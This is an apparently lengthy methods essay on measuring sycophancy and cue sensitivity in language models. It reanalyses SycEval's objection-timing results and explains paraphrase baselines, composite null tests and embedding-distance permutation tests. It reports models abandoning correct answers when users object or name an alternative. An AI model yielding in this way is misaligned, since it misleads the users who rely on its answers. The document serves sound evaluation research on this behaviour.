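SycEval compares objections made after the model answers with *preemptive* objections, made before it answers. It also strengthens the objection in steps, starting with a bare objection and adding a claim of expertise, then an invented justification, then a fake citation. On mathematics questions, models gave way to 61.75% of preemptive objections and 56.52% of later ones, a gap that SycEval attributes to timing. On medical questions, it found no significant difference.

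Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that preemptive and later objections also differ in content. At the two weaker levels, the user's later objection is only that they think the model is wrong. In the preemptive objection, the user has to name an alternative answer, because the model hasn't answered yet. The timing of the objection and whether it names an answer therefore change together. At the two stronger levels, both objections name an answer, so the problem affects only part of SycEval's overall figure.

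Gupta and colleagues built the missing comparison, a later objection that names an answer, by adding "I think the answer is" and the target answer to SycEval's later objection. Comparing this version with the original later objection measures the effect of naming an answer, while comparing it with the preemptive objection measures the effect of timing when both name an answer.

They ran the test on multiple-choice questions, sampling 20 replies per question in each condition, and measured the *follow rate*, the share of replies that match the target answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 28.2% after the original later objection, 77.1% after the later objection that named an answer, and 44.0% after the preemptive objection, which also named one. Naming an answer therefore raised the follow rate by 48.9 points, and when both objections named one, objecting early *lowered* it by 33.1 points.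 Comparing the preemptive objection with only the original later one would seem to confirm SycEval's result.

Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern. Naming raised its follow rate by 45.7 points, and objecting early lowered it by 14.3. Qwen3-4B differed, as naming raised its follow rate by only 14.1 points and objecting early still raised it by 20.2. A second run gave almost the same figures.

Part of the naming effect is unsurprising, because a model can't deliberately adopt an answer it hasn't been given. The share of correct answers that models abandoned is more informative. Naming an answer raised this share from 29.3% to 59.2% for Llama and from 18.5% to 43.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, so it did more than tell these models which answer to switch to. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 2.0% to 1.0%. That model's naming effect came from questions it had first answered wrongly, where the user named the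 right answer.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the instruction on how to format the reply, which benchmarks include so that a program can grade the answers. On the same 36 questions, moving it from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give in to the objection 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The difference between the models was significant (p = 0.0059), though not under the paper's strictest correction for multiple tests. The instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two positions.

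### The free-form results

Gupta and colleagues then repeated the audit with free-text answers to SycEval's mathematics and medical questions. A separate model wrote the objections and graded the replies. Naming an answer in the objection raised Llama's follow rate by an average of 26.8 points across the four levels of objection strength. The effect was 49.5 points for a bare objection and 47.5 for one with a claim of expertise. At the two stronger levels, where SycEval's own text already names an answer, the effect fell to 5.9 and 4.3 points and was no longer significant. This is strong evidence that naming an answer caused the effect, because it largely disappeared when both templates named one.

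With naming held fixed, early objections lowered Llama's follow rate by 14.4 points. For Qwen3-4B, naming added 15.1 points and early objections added 5.7, which was not significant. Across both formats, naming raised the follow rate by 14.1 to 49.5 points, and the timing result reversed in three of five combinations of model and format. Two of those reversals come from Llama, so they aren't independent.

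The free-form test of the format instruction was better controlled because the researchers moved the identical sentence. Moving it into the question lowered Llama's follow rate by 5.1 points. Qwen3-4B's rate changed by 0.7 points, and a further test confirmed that any real effect was probably smaller than 4.5 points.

Even the corrected comparison doesn't isolate timing completely. In the free-form version, the user objects preemptively by saying they have "seen it claimed" that an answer is right, but begins the later objection with "I think". A model may defer more to a user's own opinion than to a secondhand claim, which could explain some of the reversal.

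All these questions had known answers, which the researchers needed to tell whether a model had switched away from a correct answer or toward one. Known answers aren't necessary for finding the fault in the templates, which anyone can see by reading the prompts side by side, or for counting how often a reply adopts the answer the user named. An evaluator of open-ended advice could easily make the same mistake. Suppose one user replies to the model's advice with "Are you sure?" and another asks at the outset, "My partner says I should open the bakery. Should I?" Only the second message names a course of action, so a difference in how often the model endorses opening the bakery can't be attributed to timing. The effect sizes may not carry over, since Gupta and colleagues tested three small models on one benchmark.

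### Checks for a prompt template

Before collecting any replies, an evaluator can compare all the versions of a prompt side by side and account for every difference, paying particular attention to five features.

- Length: opposed cues should have about the same number of words, and a neutral prompt may need a filler sentence to match them. The filler needs testing too. When Gupta and colleagues added a sentence saying that the user had been looking at the question again that evening, Llama gave way on 70.0% of multiple-choice replies instead of 59.5%. The sentence contains no argument, but it may suggest a persistent user.
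- Position: the cue should appear in the same place in every version, or in each place equally often. *SyPS* puts its six social cues before the situation and its instruction to judge independently after it, so comparing the instruction with a social cue also compares two positions.
- Named target: if one version mentions a particular recommendation, the others should too. "My gut says yes" points to opening the bakery, while "my gut says no" rules that out without saying what to do instead. "My gut says stay in my job" would be a closer match for "my gut says open the bakery".
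- Answer-format instruction: any request for a short reply or a clear verdict should have the same wording and appear in the same turn of the conversation. When Gupta and colleagues moved SycEval's request for a concise response into the free-form question, Llama's typical reply grew from 175 characters to 509. For advice, it may be better to leave such an instruction out, because a shorter reply has less room for warnings.
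- Question or statement: "My gut says yes" asserts something, while "Is my gut right to say yes?" asks the model to assess it. An evaluator who wants to compare a confident user with a doubtful one should use statements for both, or questions for both, because this choice can itself affect how much a model agrees.

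## Separating the cue's effect from random variation and rewording

Suppose an evaluator finds, with a careful pair of prompts, that the bakery advice becomes more encouraging when the user adds "my gut says yes". The advice might also have changed if the user had sent the original message twice, or had written "quit a secure job" instead of "leave a steady job". The evaluator needs to show that the cue affects the advice more than resending or rewording the message does.

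*Sampling noise* is the variation among replies to one unchanged prompt. *Wording sensitivity* is the variation caused by changes to the prompt that should not affect the substance of the answer, such as paraphrasing. The evaluator measures it by making one of these changes, called a *baseline edit*. Collecting many replies to each prompt controls for sampling noise but not for wording sensitivity.

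### Why more replies are not enough

In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) collected yes-or-no answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the prompt "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time. When they added two dots to the name, making it "R.A. Fisher", the model answered "yes" 94.8% of the time.

With 20 replies to each version, an evaluator would typically see about 17 and 19 "yes" answers, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.6. Acharyya and colleagues collected 168,700 replies to each version, and the p-value was practically zero. The significance test worked correctly, because the dots did change the distribution of answers. But with enough replies, an evaluator who relies on such a test will declare a cue influential even if its effect is no larger than that of two dots.

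The arithmetic behind this appears in a framework for measuring error in AI evaluations by Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In a simplified form, if an evaluator averages over V wordings of a question and collects R replies to each, the variance of the average is

σ²(wording) / V + σ²(sampling) / (V × R).

Increasing R, the number of replies per wording, reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the true endorsement rate for the bakery averages 40% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 2,000 replies to one wording, the standard error of the estimated average is about 5.1 points, nearly all of it from variation between wordings. If the 2,000 replies are instead split evenly across ten wordings, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points.

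Sampling noise can be zero even when wording sensitivity is large. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put questions from an international values survey to 12 models. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings, and it gave the same answers every time they repeated a prompt. They then varied the tone of the instructions and the description of the person the model was meant to answer as. When the model rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale of 1 to 10, 25 of 29 versions produced a rating different from its most common one. Some versions were friendly and others combative, so these edits went further than a paraphrase. Still, an evaluator who only repeated a single prompt would have found no background variation.

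Both kinds of variation persist in the newest models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on easy questions in groups of four close variants, with six tries at each variant. A model passed a group only if it answered every variant correctly every time. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on just one variant. Testing a model repeatedly on one prompt would therefore often give a misleading picture of how it handles close variants of that prompt. These questions have correct answers, and some variants change the answer, so the result isn't a pure measure of sensitivity to wording.

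For open-ended answers, whether the prompt or repeated sampling explains more of the variation depends on which feature the evaluator measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies per prompt from each model. The choice of prompt explained 36.4% of the variation in how original the ideas were, and repeated sampling explained 10.6%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4.2% and repeated sampling 33.7%. The 36.4% overstates the effect of rewording because some prompts also added an example or gave the model a creative persona.

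Other researchers have found little sensitivity to wording. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall score, while the choice of judge accounted for 43.8%. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to crude scoring. When a language model checked whether answers matched the reference in meaning, the standard deviation of accuracy across paraphrased prompts was less than two percentage points. But both results concern scores averaged over many questions, and an average can stay almost unchanged when paraphrases help on some questions and hurt on others. The results are therefore weak evidence that rewording wouldn't change the advice given to one baker.

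### Testing the cue against a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues propose comparing the effect of a cue with the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They began with 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, leaving out those where the patient's gender matters clinically. When they swapped the gender, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When they instead paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% figure is not enough by itself to show gender bias.

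The result was different for a 70-billion-parameter version, which changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a significant difference (p = 0.038). Gender did seem to affect the larger model's answers, but the excess over paraphrasing was 1.4 percentage points, about a fifth of the raw 7.4%.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. On a separate set of patient descriptions, Yang and colleagues had another model paraphrase between 5% and 60% of the tokens. As that share rose, the proportion of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that changed on whether the patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless if it were compared with a complete rewrite. Using a one-word synonym as the comparison for a long, chatty cue would make the cue look powerful.

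They measured the share of tokens that the gender swap changed and told GPT-5.2 to paraphrase a similar share. The model had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the swap's share. One patient, a 28-year-old woman, reports a "somewhat intense ache" in her arms when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of 58 tokens, and so does the matched paraphrase, which replaces "somewhat" with "fairly".

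Yang and colleagues then returned to the dataset from MedPerturb, which had reported that models respond to a patient's gender and style of writing. The dataset contains 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add uncertain phrases such as "I think", or add colorful language such as "really" and exclamation marks. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests of these edits, using two Llama models and five measures of change. Only five tests showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase, and all five involved colorful language and the smaller model.

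The correction for the number of tests was strict and the sample was small (100 patients), so modest effects could have gone undetected. It was also difficult to match paraphrases to the two style edits, which typically rewrote more than half of the text. Most of the failed matches were paraphrases that changed too little. This makes the style edits look stronger by comparison, so it can't explain why so few tests were significant.

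Yang and colleagues would have reached a different conclusion if they had relied on a simpler baseline, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment". Colorful language changed the larger model's answers about managing at home 10 percentage points more often than the added sentence did, but only 2 points more often than a matched paraphrase did, and the 2-point difference was not significant. Much of the apparent effect of style may therefore have come from the amount of text that changed.

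They also ran the weaker check that many evaluators would use, comparing each edit with sampling noise alone. They drew ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, then tested whether the answers before and after the edit differed more than repeated answers to the same prompt would. The difference exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of four edits, three questions and two models. In 12 of those 14, the difference did not significantly exceed the paraphrase baseline on any measure.

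This is good evidence that controlling for sampling noise isn't enough, but it doesn't show that rewording explains all 12 effects. The paraphrase test is harder to pass with the same number of patients, because it requires showing that one difference is larger than another, while the sampling test only requires showing that two sets of answers differ. The two tests also use different statistics, and Yang and colleagues don't estimate how much each of these factors contributed.

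A test that rejects so many effects might be unable to detect any. To check this, the researchers used a *positive control*, an edit that ought to change the answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed 87% of the time for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than with the paraphrase. They also used a *negative control*, an edit that should not change the answer, by asking the same question after making the patient one year older. On the smaller model, four of the five measures found no significant effect and one was borderline (p = 0.046). The test can therefore detect a very large effect and mostly doesn't flag a trivial one. The effects of cues like a gut feeling probably lie between these extremes, where the controls provide little evidence of how well the test performs.

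### A range of equivalent wordings

Acharyya and colleagues build wording sensitivity into the *null hypothesis*, the assumption of no effect that a significance test starts from. Ordinarily, the null hypothesis here would be that two prompts have exactly the same rate of "yes" answers. Their *composite null* instead allows any rate within the range that equivalent wordings produce. A cue counts as influential only if it moves the rate outside that range.

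Suppose five equivalent wordings of the neutral bakery question produce endorsement rates of 34%, 38%, 40%, 43% and 47%. The composite null then covers every rate from 34% to 47%. If "my gut says yes" raises the rate to 60%, that is higher than the rate for any of the five wordings. A rate of 45% would be unremarkable because it falls within the range, even if a huge number of replies showed that it differed from the original wording's 40%.

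The true rates are unknown, so the evaluator estimates them by sampling. The test statistic is the distance from the cued prompt's estimated rate to the nearest estimated rate among the equivalent wordings:

T = min |p̂(wording) − p̂(cue)|.

The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if T exceeds a threshold. In the example, a cued rate of 60% gives T = 13 points, and a cued rate of 45% gives T = 2. The evaluator uses a small pilot sample to estimate the range roughly, then uses that estimate to choose the threshold, the number of wordings and the number of replies to each. Using more wordings covers the range better, but it also makes it more likely that one of the estimates will fall close to the cued rate by chance. The number of replies per wording therefore has to grow faster than the square of the number of wordings.

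For the Fisher question, Acharyya and colleagues treated variations such as "Professor RA Fisher" and "worked as a statistician" as equivalent. With these included, the test rarely rejected the null for the two dots. It did so more often when the researchers replaced "statistician" with "geneticist", and more often still with "eugenicist", which would change the question for most people.

The mathematical guarantees cover only yes-or-no answers and require a lot of data. In this example, the smallest number of replies that kept false alarms below the chosen 10% level was two million. The whole experiment used more than 20 million one-word replies from a small model, which took about 100 hours on a single processor and cost about $200. The same number of full replies about opening a bakery would cost far more.

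The evaluator also has a great deal of discretion over which wordings to list. Adding a wording can widen the range but never narrow it, so a generous list makes almost any cue look harmless. Acharyya and colleagues' list includes "biostatistician" as an equivalent of "statistician", which is debatable. It would be sensible to settle the list before collecting any replies to the cued prompt.

### Is this bar too high?

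One reason to think so is that paraphrases can change the meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even a small rewording of a patient's description may shift its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. In one of their own examples, the patient with the aching arms originally asks whether she should be worried, but a long paraphrase has her ask whether to be worried "or consider this urgent". A model deciding whether she should visit a clinic could reasonably respond to the added question about urgency. The baseline then includes the effect of a real change in meaning, and the cue's effect has to exceed that baseline.

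Writing equivalent prompts is hard. Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups of questions left after testing the originals on people, and a quality check then removed 115 of them for reasons that included ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task. Most paraphrase baselines probably haven't been checked as thoroughly. When a cue's effect doesn't exceed the baseline, the evaluator should conclude only that it was indistinguishable from the effect of these paraphrases, not that the cue had no effect.

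More seriously, measuring only the size of a change ignores its direction. Suppose a paraphrase changes 14 answers in 100, seven toward "yes" and seven toward "no", while a cue changes seven, all toward "yes". The paraphrase changes twice as many answers, but only the cue makes "yes" more common.

A test of the composite null can miss a consistent effect in a similar way. For example, the evaluator might add a milder cue, "I'm a little excited about this", to each of the five wordings of the bakery question.

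| Wording | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 40% |
| B | 38% | 43% |
| C (the original) | 40% | 46% |
| D | 43% | 48% |
| E | 47% | 53% |

With the cue, the original wording's rate is 46%, within the range of 34% to 47%, so the composite null is not rejected. But the cue raised the rate for all five wordings. If it were equally likely to raise or lower each rate, the chance of all five rising would be 1 in 32. The average rise is 5.6 points, so if 100,000 people sent a message like this, adding the cue would lead to about 5,600 more of them being told to go ahead. Rewording causes larger differences, but those would partly cancel out because people word their questions differently, while the cue's effect would accumulate.

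The biographies of professors and nurses are a real example, since swapping the gender lowered the odds of "professor" but rarely changed Qwen3-32B's choice. To measure the direction, Yang and colleagues used the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by the probability of "nurse". They then fitted the equation

change in log-odds = β × d + error,

where the change is measured from the paraphrased biography, and d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. Because they used equal numbers of men's and women's biographies, anything that both kinds of swap have in common cancels out. The estimate of β was about −0.5, and the probability of getting such a result by chance was vanishingly small.

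How much this shift matters depends on the probabilities before it. If the two professions had been equally likely, a shift of −0.5 would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. But the log-odds in this experiment were typically around 15 or 20 either way. At 15, the same shift changes the odds of "professor" from about 3.3 million to one to 2 million to one, a difference nobody would notice. When the options are closer to equally likely, as is common when people ask for advice, a shift of the same size could matter a great deal.

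The difference between size and direction also affects how to read the paper's null result on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 decisions about people. When Yang and colleagues changed the person from white to Black, the log-odds of a "yes" from Llama-3.1-70B rose by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. None of the benchmark's 14 comparisons of race, gender and age significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline, but none of the five measures they used there records whether an answer moved toward "yes" or "no". If the paraphrases changed the decisions just as much but in both directions, the average rise of 1.00 would still be good evidence that race had an effect.

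Harmless edits can also shift answers in a consistent direction, so a consistent direction alone doesn't prove that the cue had an effect. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used an old model, GPT-2 Large, to decide whether patients should receive pain medication. Paraphrasing the patient's description significantly shifted the average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons, before correction for multiple tests. An evaluator should therefore check whether baseline edits shift answers in the same direction as the cue. Using opposed cues helps because a shift that almost any edit would cause should appear with both cues and cancel out when the two are compared.

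### Rewording the cue

The paraphrase baseline measures how much answers change when the evaluator rewords the question. The evaluator can also reword the cue to check whether its effect stays in the same direction. *SyPS* did this for three kinds of cue, comparing the original wording of each with two paraphrases. On one dataset, an instruction to judge independently lowered the measure of sycophancy by 0.196 in its original wording and by an average of 0.182 in the paraphrases. On another, the figures were 0.042 and 0.029. The effect was in the same direction on both datasets, though two paraphrases are a fairly weak test.

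*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that process both images and text, tested three extra wordings of each kind of user pressure. On the log-odds scale, sycophancy varied 2.1 times as much between kinds of pressure as between paraphrases of the same kind. That was enough to separate the two strongest kinds from each other and from the rest, but not to rank all of the weaker ones.

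Cues about a user's identity seem to be less stable. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that a model's responses differ more when the same group is signaled in different ways than when different groups are signaled in the same way. For example, a test might signal a person's group by name or by dialect, and this choice can reverse the direction of the measured difference between groups. When that happens, an evaluator can report the effect of a particular name or dialect but has little basis for a general claim about how the model treats the group.

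### What carries over to free text

Yang and colleagues' most sensitive measures compare the probabilities that a model assigns to a fixed set of options. One is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P / M) over the options. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer stays the same, but the divergence rises to about 0.02.

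In simulations with effects of known size, this kind of measure detected moderate effects reliably, while measures based on the final answers usually missed them. The difference was largest when nearly all the answers were the same. When a model said "yes" to 99 of 100 cases, two of the answer-based measures detected nothing, no matter how large the simulated effect was.

Free-text advice has no fixed set of options, so these probabilities aren't available. An evaluator could look up the probability of each possible first word, but would learn almost nothing about the advice from whether a reply begins with "Opening" or "It". The developers of some models, including Claude, don't provide the necessary probabilities.

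The evaluator can still collect replies to the neutral prompt, to matched paraphrases of it and to the cued prompt, and then compare how much the cue changes the replies with how much paraphrasing does. But if the evaluator sorts the replies into a few labels, the comparison will have the same weakness as the answer-based measures, because a model that advises caution in 99 of 100 replies can become much less cautious without any label changing. Yang and colleagues' test of direction should transfer better, because it needs only a number for each reply, such as a rating of how strongly the reply supports the plan.

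If a language model rates the replies, its ratings also depend on how its instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures this effect by subtracting the disagreement between a judge's repeated verdicts from the disagreement when its instructions are reworded. Rewording changed verdicts more than repetition did, especially when the judge gave ratings instead of choosing between answers. The evaluator should therefore use the same judge and instructions for the cued and baseline replies.

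Comparing free-text answers by their embeddings doesn't solve the problem either. Acharyya and colleagues asked the small model Gemma 2 2B to describe why Fisher was a great statistician, again with and without the dots, and the test on the replies' embeddings still reported a difference far too often. They had no composite null for free text to use instead and left developing one to future work.

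## Comparing answers by embedding distance

To compare replies by their embeddings, an evaluator can treat each embedding as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The *cosine similarity* of two replies measures how closely their arrows point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two embeddings, and |a| is the length of arrow a. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. A single similarity is hard to interpret, because any two replies about opening a bakery will be fairly similar. But if the cue affects the replies, a neutral reply and a cued reply should usually be less similar than two neutral replies.

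### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba and colleagues built a significance test on this comparison and called it *distribution-based perturbation analysis*. It needs no access to the model's internals. The evaluator tests a cue in five steps.

1. Sample k replies to the neutral prompt and k replies to the cued prompt.
2. Embed all 2k replies.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of neutral replies, and of every pair that combines a neutral reply with a cued one.
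4. Measure how much these two collections of similarities differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
5. Shuffle the 2k replies, deal them into two new groups of k, and repeat steps 3 and 4 as if the first group were the neutral one. Do this many times.

With 20 replies per prompt, there are 190 neutral pairs and 400 mixed pairs. The neutral pairs show how much replies vary when nothing in the prompt changes. If the cue had no effect, the labels "neutral" and "cued" would be arbitrary, and the real grouping would look like any other shuffle. The p-value is

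p = (1 + c) / (1 + B),

where B is the number of shuffles and c is how many of them produced a divergence at least as large as the real one. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Shuffling the replies rather than the similarities is important because one odd neutral reply lowers 39 similarities at once (19 with other neutral replies and 20 with cued ones). Counting each similarity as separate evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is. An earlier version of the method, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), assumed that the similarities were interchangeable. The 2025 version drops that assumption.

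In one case study, the researchers asked several models a medical question, then repeated it after an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected four other roles, but not the four medical ones, to change the answers. For GPT-4, the divergence was between 0.20 and 0.25 for the medical roles, never significant. It was 0.32 for the comedian (p < 0.001) and 0.28 for a reviewer at an AI conference (p < 0.01). The results for a child (0.27) and a robot from the future (0.15) were not significant.

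A divergence of 0.20 doesn't by itself show that the role had any influence, because two collections of similarities differ somewhat even when the cue does nothing. Only the shuffles show how large that difference usually is. The smaller models followed no clear pattern. Gemma-2-9B's replies changed significantly for three of the medical roles and for none of the other roles. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but the test may also need more replies, since it didn't detect an effect even for the comedian role.

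In another case study, they asked models for advice on a patient's risk of heart disease. They made some edits that should not matter, such as changing the patient's name, and some that should, such as changing the cholesterol level enough to call for different treatment. They calculated how often the test flagged each kind. Phi-3 did best when the limit on false alarms was 1%, and Mistral-7B did best when it was 5%. An evaluator of cues can copy this design to check whether the test reacts more to a relevant fact than to an irrelevant one.

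### Energy distance

The procedure can miss a cue's effect because it never compares the cued replies with one another. Suppose half of the neutral replies recommend opening the bakery and half recommend against it, while every cued reply recommends opening it. For simplicity, assume that replies with the same advice have identical embeddings. Two neutral replies then match about half the time, and so do a neutral reply and a cued one. The two collections of similarities are nearly the same, so the divergence is close to zero, even though the cue has raised the share of replies that recommend opening from 50% to 100%.

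The *energy distance* avoids this problem by including the cued pairs:

E = 2 × (mean neutral–cued distance) − (mean neutral–neutral distance) − (mean cued–cued distance).

If replies that disagree are a distance of 1 apart, the energy distance in the example is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance* (2025) traces the test to two statistical papers from 2004 and gives the conditions under which energy distance is zero only for identical distributions. Ordinary straight-line distance meets these conditions.

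Cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, does not meet these conditions. For vectors of length 1, it equals half the *squared* straight-line distance, and *Change Points via Probabilistically Pruned Objectives* (2015) notes that with squared distances the statistic can detect only a change in the average. It could therefore miss the effect of a gut feeling that made some replies more encouraging and others less so. Straight-line distance is safer, but *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes that in spaces with very many dimensions it detects only differences in the average and the total spread.

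The choice of measure affected the results for the medical roles. When Rauba and colleagues repeated their role experiment with different measures, the energy distance flagged all eight roles as significant, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence flagged only the reviewer and the child. They describe the measures as comparatively consistent about significance, which seems too strong given that these two disagreed on six of the eight roles. The effect sizes are more informative. With cosine-based energy distance, every medical role scored 0.01, compared with 0.11 for the comedian and 0.14 for the child. "Act as a doctor" probably did change the replies, but only slightly.

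### A worked example

Imagine embeddings with a single dimension, so that each reply is a point on a line. Three neutral replies lie at 0, 1 and 2, and three cued replies lie at 4, 5 and 6. The nine distances between a neutral and a cued reply average 4. Within each set, the three distances are 1, 1 and 2, which average 4/3. The energy statistic is

E = 2 × 4 − 4/3 − 4/3 ≈ 5.33.

There are 20 ways to split six replies into two labelled groups of three. Exchanging the replies at 2 and 4, for example, gives the groups {0, 1, 4} and {2, 5, 6} and a statistic of only 0.89. Only the real split and the same split with its labels swapped reach 5.33, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. This misses the usual threshold of 0.05 even though the two groups are completely separated. With four replies per prompt and the same complete separation, there are 70 splits and p = 2/70, or about 0.029.

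Software may report a different value of E for the same data. The formula in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) also includes each reply's zero distance to itself in the averages, which gives 6.22 here and leaves the p-value unchanged. With 20 replies per prompt, there are about 138 billion splits, so the software tries a random selection of them.

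An evaluator can also combine several questions into one test. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a way to check whether a company has changed the model behind an online service. The method calculates an energy distance for each prompt, adds these up, and shuffles replies only within each prompt. If two questions each gave three fully separated replies per version, and the evaluator shuffled each question's replies independently, 4 of the 400 combined splits would be as extreme as the real one, for a p-value of 0.01. An evaluator can therefore detect an influence from a few replies to each of many questions, even when no single question would reveal it.

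### Reading the result

A significant result means that neutral and cued replies differ in some way that the embedding registers. That may be enough for monitoring an online service, where any change is a reason to look closer, but it leaves out most of what someone studying a cue wants to know. *Laplacian U-Processes for Multiple Change-Point Detection in Dependent Text Networks* (2026) points out that a single distance doesn't show which feature of the language changed, and it treats the energy distance as equivalent to another popular measure, the maximum mean discrepancy. The result also has no direction, so it doesn't show whether "my gut says yes" made the advice bolder or more cautious. The evaluator also still needs paraphrases or a composite null as a baseline.

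A non-significant result leaves open whether the replies changed. The test might miss a change because the cue is a small part of a long message. When Rauba and colleagues lengthened the prompt to 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect, not even the comedian. The role may matter less in a long prompt, or its effect may be harder to detect. The test might also miss a change if the embedding places two replies close together even though a reader would call them opposites.

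### Opposite advice in similar words

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested whether embeddings reflect a person's opinion or only their wording. They had GPT-4o rewrite opinions from online deliberations in two ways, once with the same opinion in new words and once with the opinion reversed but most of the words kept. In one example, a participant wrote that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" produced a text with a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while a restatement of the same view in new words scored 0.82.

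The table shows how often four embedding models placed the right text closer. Guessing would score 50%. For the real statements, the right text is the one the participant rated more highly.

| Embedding model | Real statements | Rewritten statements |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

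Blair and colleagues explain this by splitting the similarity of two texts into a part that comes from their opinions and a part that comes from everything else, such as topic and wording. Cosine similarity adds the two. In real statements, people who share an opinion often share vocabulary, so the two parts tend to agree. In the rewritten statements they conflict, and wording usually has the larger effect on the total.

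Negation causes the same problem. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. This example is worse than average, since the paraphrase was closer 77% of the time among pairs that people had judged almost equivalent. A single negation may affect similarity even less in a long passage. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a long sentence about grants differ only by the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

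Newer and larger embedding models still do not reliably distinguish opposing views on the same topic. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested three models on finding arguments for or against a claim. On one dataset, 39.7% of the texts that the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, retrieved were on the right topic but took the wrong side.

The permutation test can still detect reversed advice, because it depends on relative distances. If the replies were otherwise nearly identical, the test would pick up even a tiny shift in the embedding from "open it" to "don't open it". But replies to a bakery question also differ in their examples, the order of their points and the risks they mention. If those differences move the embedding more than the recommendation does, the evaluator will need many more replies to find the change, and it will look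 trivial when measured by distance.

The rewritten statements are a deliberately harsh test, and a model that changes its advice will normally change more than one word. An encouraging reply might discuss opening hours while a discouraging one discusses debt, and their embeddings will differ as a result. The evaluator would then be detecting the change of advice indirectly, through the change in vocabulary, which works only when the vocabulary changes along with the advice.

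### Warmer, longer and echoing replies

A test can also give a significant result when the advice is the same. Suppose the cued replies begin "What an exciting idea!" and then recommend the same trial season at the market, with the same warnings, as the uncued replies. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found that writing style affects how embeddings spread out even when the topic is constant, so a consistent change of tone could produce a significant distance. Similarly, a significant distance for the comedian in the role experiment could come from jokes or from different medical advice.

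Length is a better-documented confound. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the people and topics were the same at every length. With embeddings from DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare meanings, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, which was trained to compare meanings, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend.

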